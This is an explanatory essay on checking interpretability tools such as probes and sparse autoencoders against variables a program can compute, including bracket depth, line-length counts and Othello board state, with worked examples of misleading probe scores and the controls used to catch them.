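# Testing interpretability tools on variables that a program can compute

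## What is a computable latent variable, and why test interpretability tools on one?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to find out what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that engineers design the training procedure but do not specify what the model learns. Researchers have therefore built tools that take the numbers inside a network and produce a claim about them, such as that a certain layer represents the grammar of the sentence or that a certain direction stands for legal language.

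To check such a claim, we have to know the right answer beforehand, and nobody does for most of what a language model might represent. But a short program can compute a few of these quantities, such as how deeply a bracket is nested or where the pieces stand after thirty moves of chess, and a network that predicts the next symbol well may have to keep track of them too. These quantities are computable latent variables, and we can check an interpretability tool's results for them against the program's answers.

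### What there is to read inside a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. It receives each token as an integer, the token's number in a fixed vocabulary, and turns that integer into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

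Each layer adds to the vector it receives. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule at every token is:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. In a model that predicts the next token, each head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that sum to one, and brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. Attention is the only way information moves between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

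Nothing in all this carries a name. An activation in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, is a list of 2,304 unlabelled numbers.

### Three families of tools

A probe is a small supervised model, usually linear. The researcher collects activations, labels each with the value of some variable, trains the probe to predict that value from the activation, and measures how well it does on activations it was not trained on.

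A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

The d's are directions, the f's measure how strongly each direction is active, and b is a constant. For any one activation, nearly all the f's are zero. A direction and its strength f together make up a feature. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately from few features. The researcher then has to work out what each feature means, if anything.

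Attribution methods score how much each input token, component or feature contributed to a particular output. Many use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that the families of tools answer different questions. Input attribution estimates how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Probes test whether the activations encode a concept. SAEs propose units of representation, but many other decompositions are equally valid, and the units may not match human concepts or have any causal effect in the network. Researchers test for causal effects by intervening on the network. Ablation removes a component or direction and measures the change in behaviour. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to see which behaviour it carries over.

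The lack of an answer key is most a problem for SAEs, because they start without labels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that nobody knows what a gold-standard dictionary would look like. In a companion post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen writes that the main measure at the time was researchers' "gut reaction" to the inputs that activated a feature.

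More formal scores exist, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on language model activations, along with handicapped versions in which the dictionary's directions were fixed at random, the directions were kept close to a random start, or the patterns that activate each feature were fixed at random. If the usual scores track real discoveries, the handicapped versions should do far worse, but their scores were close to those of the ordinary SAEs. The handicapped versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated rating of how interpretable the features are, 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model through its features. They could still learn with the parts that weren't constrained, so some of their score reflects real learning. Even so, if a score is nearly the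 same for a learned dictionary and a partly random one, a high score isn't enough to show that the learned one is right.

### The definition, and a string of six brackets

Write x for the tokens that the model has received so far and g for a program. A computable latent variable is a quantity

z = g(x)

that is not written in x, that the program works out exactly from x, and that a model may need to track in order to predict what comes next.

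*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses the Dyck language, the set of correctly nested bracket strings such as `([{}])`. To compute the nesting depth, a program starts a counter at zero, adds one at every opening bracket and subtracts one at every closing bracket. A slightly longer program also finds the stack top, the most recently opened bracket that is still open, by keeping a list of open brackets.

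| Token | `(` | `[` | `{` | `}` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stack top after it | `(` | `[` | `{` | `[` | `(` | none |

The depth is 2 after `[` and again after `}`, so the latest token alone does not determine it. Depth and stack top are also useful for different predictions. The string can end only at depth 0, and if the language has a maximum depth, no further bracket can open once the string reaches it. The correct closing bracket depends on the stack top. After the third token, only `}` can close, but a depth of 3 is compatible with any type of bracket.

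The same scheme covers less artificial cases.

| Variable | What the model receives | What the program computes | Why prediction needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Tokens, with no signal of their order | How many tokens have come so far | The next word depends on the order of the earlier ones |
| Character count | Token numbers, with no lengths attached | Characters since the last line break | A word that does not fit goes on the next line |
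| Nesting depth | Brackets | Opening minus closing brackets so far | It settles whether the string may end |
| Parse state | The words or symbols so far | The stack of partly built phrases | The continuation has to fit the unfinished structure |
| Board state | A list of moves | The piece on every square | Only some moves are legal |

The character count is easy to underrate because people can see a line filling up, whereas a language model receives text as integers. If lines run to 50 characters and 42 are already used, an eight-letter word and the space before it would bring the total to 51, so the line has to break first. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied line breaking in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, which gave them the exact character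 count at every token for as much text as they wanted.

A token's position is latent only in models that have to infer it. Most transformers receive an explicit signal of each token's position, but Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models without one. A probe on the first layer predicted a token's position no better than chance, but within four layers a probe could read the position. The researchers conjecture that the model can in effect count a token's predecessors because its attention covers no later tokens. When they shuffled the tokens before a given point, the average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) rose from about 4 to about 11. This is good evidence that the model uses word order, but weaker evidence that it uses the absolute position the probe read, since shuffling disrupts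 every kind of order at once.

The parse state fits the definition well for a programming language, where a parser applies the grammar mechanically. It fits less well for English. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy et al., 2022) takes the parse state from a parser that keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, the parser either adds the next word to the stack or joins the top two trees, with one or the other as the head. These steps are exact, but the trees come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-annotated grammar. Some sentences are also ambiguous partway through. In one that begins "Even though the band left the party", the party may be what the band left, or the subject of a clause still to come ("the party went on"). The correct label at "party" then depends on words that the model has not yet received,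 so no g(x) can supply it.

### Scoring a tool against the label

Once every token has a label, researchers can put a number on a tool's output. Take a board-state property, which Karvonen and colleagues define as a function from a board to 0 or 1, such as "there is a knight on f3". Since the model receives only moves, the program replays the game and then looks at the square. Now suppose that the knight is there in 400 of 10,000 positions, and that some SAE feature is active in 100 positions, 95 of them with the knight in place. Precision, the share of the feature's alarms that are correct, is 0.95. Recall, the share of the real cases that it catches, is 95 out of 400, or about 0.24. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

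F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 0.38 because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. Plain accuracy would overstate how well the feature performs, because a feature that never fired would be correct on 96 per cent of positions.

AUROC is the usual measure for a detector that returns a graded score rather than a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold above which a score counts as a yes. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but whoever deploys one still has to choose a threshold.

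### Cells that counted, in 2015

Researchers were comparing network internals with such quantities before transformers existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one character at a time and carries a set of memory cells forward. Most cells had no obvious meaning, but a few were easy to interpret. One tracked line length by starting each line at a high value and decaying with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

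The quotation cell held its state for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could pass error signals back over only 100. The researchers think the cell first learned on short quotations and then generalised. The networks also beat a model that used only the previous 20 characters, most clearly on special characters that require long-range memory, which suggests that tracking such things improved prediction. But Karpathy and colleagues found the cells by eye. They did not score how well a cell matched line length or test whether a method for finding cells would have missed others. Probes, which became popular over the next few years, provided such scores.

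### Three kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the label that a tool's output is scored against. It can be something researchers planted, people judged, or a program computed, and each source provides certainty about something different.

Researchers can be certain what a model or dataset contains if they plant it themselves. *Tracr*, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a readable program, such as one that sorts a list or checks parentheses, into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the mechanism before they test a tool on it. Others skip the network and plant directions in artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE a dictionary of the correct size. When some directions were far more frequent than others, as in real models, three of the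 four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, yet they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data, which would have looked like a decent result without the list of planted directions.

The drawback of planting is that it tests tools on the researchers' model of a network instead of a real one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) acknowledge this in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 planted directions, some of which tend to fire together and some of which fire only when a more general one does. Every activation in the benchmark is a sum of directions, exactly as the designers of SAEs assume, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails it is unlikely to work on a real language model, but passing shows only that the SAE works if the assumption is true.

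Human labels cover the concepts that matter most to users, but they are also the least certain. The benchmarks that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines include tests of whether a few SAE features are enough to classify a text's language or a person's profession. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches features of image models to concepts that annotators had marked, then checks the match on synthetic pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. Labels like these record annotators' judgments of what is present, and annotators can disagree or overlook things. The shortcuts that replace annotators are crude. For example, a search for the metal "lead" also finds the verb. It is even harder to label whether a speaker means to deceive.

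A computed label is exact, takes almost no effort to produce, and applies to networks that learned from data on their own. If the program gives a depth of 3, the input's depth is 3, but the network may not represent that depth anywhere, because it may have solved its task another way. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a large set of models trained to classify bracket strings. In the training data, a string has as many closing as opening brackets exactly when its brackets nest correctly, so a model can earn a perfect score by checking either property. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as `())(`, which has two of each bracket but does not nest correctly. A model that only compares totals has no need to store the stack top, even though the stack top is a well-defined label.

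Experienced researchers run into this too. Gurnee and colleagues began their study of line breaks with probes and patching but made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. For example, they did not know to separate the width of the line from the number of characters already in it, though a program could have computed both.

A low score against a computed label can therefore mean either that the tool missed the variable or that the network does not hold it in that form. With a planted label, only the first explanation is possible. To rule out the second, researchers need evidence about the network that does not come from the tool being tested. Karvonen's post gives three pieces of such evidence for the chess and Othello models. Linear probes recover over 99 per cent of the board, directions taken from those probes can change the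 model's play in predictable ways, and the models make legal moves at least 99.8 per cent of the time in games far too numerous to memorise. He does not claim a "strong guarantee" that the models track the board, but calls it a reasonable assumption.

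## Can a probe read a variable that we can compute, and when is its score misleading?

Karvonen argues that the chess and Othello models track the board, partly on the evidence that linear probes recover over 99 per cent of it. How strongly such a figure supports the claim depends on how the researchers trained and tested the probe. A probe may score well because the network has computed the variable. But the probe may also have learned to compute the variable itself, relied on a correlation with the current token, or predicted the variable from input information that remains in the activations. The last can happen even if the network's weights are random.

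### A probe test, step by step

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations contain nesting depth.

1. Compute the labels. A counter records the depth after every token of every bracket string.
2. Collect the activations. The model reads the same strings, and we save its activation h at one layer for every token. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Split the data. Some strings go into a test set that the probe never sees in training. It is safer to hold out whole strings than single tokens, because neighbouring tokens have much of their context in common.
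4. Fit the probe to the training set.
5. Score it on the test set, and compare the score with what we would get by always guessing the commonest depth.

Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the variable becomes readable. If the depths run from 0 to 10, a linear probe has the form

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where A holds one row of weights for each of the eleven depths and b holds one constant for each. Softmax exponentiates the eleven scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b so that the correct depths get high probabilities. (For a board, as in the Othello work, each square needs a classifier like this.) We can also treat depth as a number and fit ŷ = w·h + b. The usual score is then R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse than that.

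A linear probe can only weigh and add the numbers it receives, so if it succeeds, the variable must already be nearly explicit in those numbers. Many researchers have instead used small neural networks as probes, because a model might store a variable in a form that no weighted sum can recover. But a more powerful probe can compute more of the variable itself, rather than read it from the model.

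### Sentence length, word order and nested sums

Probe scores could already mislead in the early experiments. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole sentence. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia sentences to predict which of eight length bins a sentence fell into and which of two of its words came first. Some of the embeddings came from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input, and others were averages of the sentence's word vectors.

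The averages did surprisingly well on length, reaching 45 to 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for always guessing the most common bin. The score fell only slightly when Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one. This is probably because word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel, so the average shrinks as the sentence grows. For n independent vectors centred on zero, its typical size is proportional to 1/√n. The probe could therefore read the length although no part of the system counted words.

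An average of word vectors cannot hold word order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average. Yet a probe given the average and two words from the sentence could tell which came first 70 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. When Adi and colleagues gave the probe only the two words, its accuracy fell by about three points. Some English words tend to come before others, and the probe had learned which. On sentences with shuffled words, its accuracy with the averages fell to chance. With the LSTM's embeddings, its accuracy had been as high as 91 per cent and fell only a little on shuffled sentences, so those embeddings did hold the order.

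In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used probes to choose between two accounts of how a network does arithmetic. They trained a GRU, a network similar to an LSTM, to work out sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time. The network could solve the innermost bracket first and keep the unfinished results on a stack, or it could keep a running total and remember whether the current bracket adds or subtracts. After the network reads the 3, the first method gives −1, the value inside the current bracket, and the second gives 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3.

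A program can compute both sequences, so Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe for each. On expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the stack method's values. Testing both variables is better than testing whether one is readable, because a probe that could fit anything would have fitted both. The match with the running total was still only approximate. The probes did poorly on expressions that nest to the right, such as (1 + (2 − (3 + 4))), and their predictions changed smoothly where the true total jumps.

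Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, presented ten probing tasks and tried to prevent shortcuts in advance. One task was to predict the depth of a sentence's parse tree. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so the researchers sampled sentences to remove this correlation, including one of 22 tokens with a depth of only 5. The sampling worked, since a classifier given only the sentence length scored 18.1 per cent, compared with 17.9 per cent for always guessing the most common depth.

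Their other precautions were less successful. For the task of naming the tense of the main verb, no verb form appeared in both training and test sentences, but a classifier given only which words were present still reached 78 per cent. Most sentences keep to one tense, so the other verbs often indicated the answer. The labels also had errors, because they came from an automatic parser. A hand check of 200 sentences found that the parser was right about the number of the subject (singular or plural) in 88 per cent. Embeddings from a network trained to imitate the parser scored 95 per cent, presumably because the network had learned the parser's mistakes.

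### Reading a tree from distances

Depth is one number per word, but a parse tree relates every word to every other. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, turned the tree into something a linear map could recover. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of edges on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's companion post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is one edge from "was", while "store", right next to it in the sentence, is four edges away. The structural probe looks for a matrix B such that

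‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of edges between word i and word j

The probe subtracts one word's activation from the other's, applies B, and takes the squared length. Training minimises the absolute difference between this squared length and the words' distance in the parse tree, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence and then over sentences. To draw a tree for a new sentence, we compute the distance between every pair of words and connect all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. A second probe of the same kind fits ‖Bhᵢ‖² to each word's depth in the tree, which gives the links a direction.

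Squaring the distance suits trees because the result can equal the number of edges between two words. If each edge is a step of length one, at right angles to all the others, then two words four edges apart are separated by four such steps. By Pythagoras, their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Hewitt and Manning found suitable maps for ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and for BERT, an early transformer from Google, but not for baselines such as word vectors without context. This was good evidence that the trees came from what the models had learned. It didn't show how much of the score came from easy cases, since grammatically linked words in English are often next to each other.

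*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested this on BERT and two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probe was more likely to link two words the closer they stood, whether or not they were grammatically related. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For links ten levels down in the tree, the probe did about as well as a baseline that used raw distances between activations, with no training. Its average score on ordinary sentences was still clearly above that baseline, but the average doesn't show how the probe did on the cases that would best distinguish grammar from proximity.

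### What can inflate a score

If an activation preserves all the tokens so far, a strong enough probe can compute anything that a program could compute from them. With bracket strings, it could count the brackets itself. The activation also contains the current token, which is often a useful hint. After an opening bracket the depth can't be 0, and in ordinary code curly brackets may tend to appear at different depths from round ones.

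An untrained network can also account for much of a probe's score. Conneau and colleagues ran their tests on encoders with random weights. One of these scored 46.2 per cent on tree depth, slightly more than the same encoder trained to reproduce its input (45.5), and training on translation added only about five points. In another task, the probe had to detect whether a random noun or verb had replaced one of the sentence's own. The untrained encoder scored 73.3 per cent, and most of the trained ones scored about the same. Without the untrained encoders, Conneau and colleagues might have attributed these scores entirely to training.

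At the start of training, a transformer's attention weights tend to be close to uniform, so an attention head roughly averages the tokens so far. If each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, the average after n tokens is the bracket depth divided by n. An untrained model's activations can therefore contain fairly good information about the depth.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in the brain of a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar result in which a simple probe on a BERT model with fully random weights predicted, somewhat better than chance, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. It recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only the difference between the two results. In the paper's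 own trials, this removed some false findings and made others much smaller.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A randomised network is a check on the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check on the probe. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, drawn once at random and kept for every occurrence. If "runs" happens to draw "preposition", then every "runs" in the training and test sets is a preposition. Nothing the model has learned about language can help with such labels, so the only way to predict them is to recognise the word and memorise its label. The probe's accuracy on this control task shows how much it can memorise, and the measure they propose is

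selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags. But the large neural probe also gets 92.8 per cent on meaningless labels, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden units to ten lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point and more than triples the selectivity. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal, so using one does not fully rule out memorisation as the explanation for a high score.

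Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second, and 96.3 on an untrained network that mixes ELMo's word vectors at random. The probe was barely more accurate on the second layer than on the random network, but its selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first layer and 20.6 on the random network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read at the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo has learned from context.

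*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that the control task is nothing like language. A real tagger has to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in each sentence, whereas in a control task the word always has the same label, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe therefore scores worse if it needs a lot of data or a complicated fit to predict the labels accurately.

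When a variable is computed from only six kinds of bracket, any probe can memorise an arbitrary label for each kind, so control accuracy will be close to 100 per cent and selectivity close to zero or below, even if the model tracks depth perfectly. The control has to match the shortcut that the probe might be taking. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the chain, so position is the obvious shortcut. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe can use only position to predict them. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

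A careful split of the data can sometimes replace a control task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. They left out control tasks because no word appeared in more than one part of the data, so memorising words could not help a probe on the test set.

### Bracket depth in Gemma and Qwen

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, probed several computed variables side by side. They wanted to find out whether the curved arrangement that Gurnee and colleagues had found for character counts recurs for other ordered quantities. They used two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and four kinds of text:

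- bracket strings, half of them synthetic and half from real source code, with depths from 0 to 10
- Python code, with indentation levels from 0 to 5
- synthetic tables, with the row and column of each token
- web text containing numbers, labelled by order of magnitude (the whole part of the base-10 logarithm)

At each layer they trained a linear probe on 4,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000. These are the best test scores, with the layer in brackets:

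| Variable | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98.3% (12) | 99.6% (24) | 99.2% (16) |
| Indentation | 94.3% (12) | 94.7% (18) | 94.4% (24) |
| Table row | 74.6% (16) | 82.1% (22) | 80.3% (22) |
| Bracket depth | 53.8% (2) | 52.5% (6) | 57.3% (2) |
| Numeric magnitude (R²) | 0.54 (16) | 0.55 (0) | 0.69 (2) |

Picking the best layer by its test score slightly inflates all of these scores, but the column and indentation results are strong. The bracket probes, however, were right on at least 99 per cent of the training tokens but on little more than half of the test tokens.

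Bassi and Tomar attribute this to token identity. They think depth correlates with the particular bracket character, and the probe learned shortcuts from the training tokens that failed on held-out tokens with different correlations. I think this can only be part of the explanation.

If the training and test tokens come from the same mix of strings, a probe that relies on token identity should score about equally well on both, so this shortcut could not produce a gap of more than forty points.

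The size of the probe explains the gap better. A linear classifier can usually fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to about twice as many points as an activation has dimensions. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the limit is about 4,600 points. The probe was trained on 4,000 tokens, so it could probably have fitted random depths almost as well. Token identity may account for part of the 53 to 57 per cent accuracy on the test set. Bassi and Tomar compare that accuracy with 9 per cent, or one in eleven, which is the right baseline only if all depths are equally common and the token carries no information about depth. A probe given only the current token would have been a stricter comparison.

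The best bracket scores also come from early layers, where the model has had little chance to combine information across tokens, whereas table columns are most readable around the middle of the network. The token doesn't determine the depth, since an opening bracket can leave the string at any depth from 1 to 10, so Bassi and Tomar are wrong to conclude that depth is "locally computable" from the token. But the token is correlated with the depth, which makes the score hard to interpret.

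Their other bracket results have the same weakness. When they averaged the activations for each depth, a single line captured over 90 per cent of the variation between the averages in the middle and later layers. But at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stands apart, so the line may mostly separate tokens inside brackets from tokens outside them. Replacing a token's values along the three main directions with those of a token at another depth cut the probe's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.15, while doing the same along random directions barely changed it. This shows that the probe relies on the three main directions but, as Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model's output depends on them. Showing that would take an ablation or patching test scored on the model's behaviour.

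The synthetic strings were also flawed because they closed every bracket with `)`, whatever its type. A counter can still compute a depth for `([{)))`, but a model that has learned to match brackets by type may not treat that string as properly nested.

### Separating the label from its cues

A probe's score is evidence about depth only if depth varies while the cues stay fixed. Conneau and colleagues used sampling to do this for tree depth and sentence length, and the same approach works for brackets. We can choose test tokens so that each type of bracket occurs equally often at each depth. This is possible only for depths 1 to 9, because an opening bracket never leaves the depth at 0 and a closing bracket never leaves it at the maximum of 10. We can also train the probe on round and square brackets and test it on curly ones, which is similar to Datta and colleagues' split.

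Sampling can't remove every cue. In a string made only of brackets, each token changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth is even after an even number of tokens and odd after an odd number. A probe can therefore rule out about half the depths from position alone. We can measure how much accuracy such a cue provides and subtract it from the probe's score. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which probes for moral content, requires one of its probes to beat a classifier given only the words by at least ten percentage points. For brackets, we could shuffle the depths among tokens with the same bracket type and position, train a second probe on the shuffled labels, and count only the margin by which the first probe beats it.

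## Does the model store the variable in the form that we compute?

Balanced samples and shuffled labels guard against probe scores that are too high. A score can also be too low if the network stores the information in a different form from our labels. This happened with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Its makers concluded that it represents the board non-linearly. A year later, other researchers changed the labels slightly and read the board almost perfectly with linear probes.

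### Othello-GPT under two sets of labels

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, we can only work out the board by replaying the moves.

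Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next move from the earlier ones. The networks received only tokens for squares, such as D3, and no information about the rules or the shape of the board. The synthetic model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the championship model on about 140,000 games between human players. The synthetic model's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the championship model's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened with C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

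They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, but a small neural network with one hidden layer decoded the board state from the synthetic model almost without error. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

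Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the synthetic model again, but labelled the discs "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) and "yours" (the opponent's) instead of "black" and "white". The accuracy of their linear probes rose from about 75 per cent of squares with the old labels to 99.6 per cent with the new ones, slightly more than the non-linear probe. The model's attention heads also fit the new labels, since some attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

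### Why a linear probe misses the colour

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into "black" or "white", so it may seem odd that the choice matters so much. Take an occupied square. Let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t

| Owner (m) | Turn (t) | Colour (c) |
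|---|---|---|
| mine, +1 | black, +1 | black, +1 |
| mine, +1 | white, −1 | white, −1 |
| yours, −1 | black, +1 | white, −1 |
| yours, −1 | white, −1 | black, +1 |

Suppose that the activations hold m and t perfectly, each along its own direction. From these a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, a + bm + dt. Suppose also that m and t are independent and that each is +1 half the time, so their averages E[m] and E[t] are zero. The covariance between the colour and the probe's output is then

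Cov(c, a + bm + dt) = b·E[m²t] + d·E[mt²] = b·E[t] + d·E[m] = 0

because m² and t² are always 1. The output is uncorrelated with the colour whatever the weights are, and the best a softmax probe can do is give black and white equal odds. A network can therefore represent the board perfectly and still fail a linear test for colour.

The measured scores fit this explanation well. About 53 per cent of the squares are empty, and these are easy to identify because the list of moves names every square that a player has filled. A probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right on about 53 + 47/2, or 76 per cent. The linear colour probes on the synthetic model scored between 75 and 80 per cent, so they probably found nearly everything except the product.

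A non-linear probe can multiply m by t itself. The sum m + t is 2 or −2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, so c = |m + t| − 1, and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe was good evidence that the trained model computed the board state, since the same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, but it couldn't show in which form the model stored the board. A linear probe trained only on positions with black to move would have given a clue, because t is always +1 in those positions, so "black" and "mine" are the same label.

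Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron counts as a linear representation only if we take the squared distance, rather than the distance, as the variable. The square is arguably the more natural choice because Newton's law uses it.

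### 192 directions or a shared scheme

Even the successful linear probes leave open how the model organises the board. They consist of 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, and nothing in them connects "D3 is mine" with "D4 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe out of shared parts. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each label, and a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix B. The score for label c on square s is

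score = rₛᵀ B f_c

The idea is that B is a sum over the squares of the board, where each square contributes the product of its own vector and the vector for whatever is on it. Multiplying B by rₛ and f_c then tests for one particular pairing of square and contents.

This probe matched the linear probes' 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. A linear probe could make most of that saving too, because a softmax over three labels depends only on the differences between the scores. A third of the linear probe's parameters are therefore redundant, and removing them leaves 65,536. The rest of the saving comes from describing each square with 52 numbers rather than 64, which is a real but small compression.

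The square vectors also form a curved surface that follows the rows and columns of the board. This is suggestive, but Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the board's grid even in probes trained on an untrained network, so the same comparison would be useful here. The clearest result is that Lee and colleagues could calculate the ordinary linear probes from the parts of their own. The same activations fit both descriptions, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model uses 192 unrelated directions or combines squares with labels.

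### When the tokens leave the state uncertain

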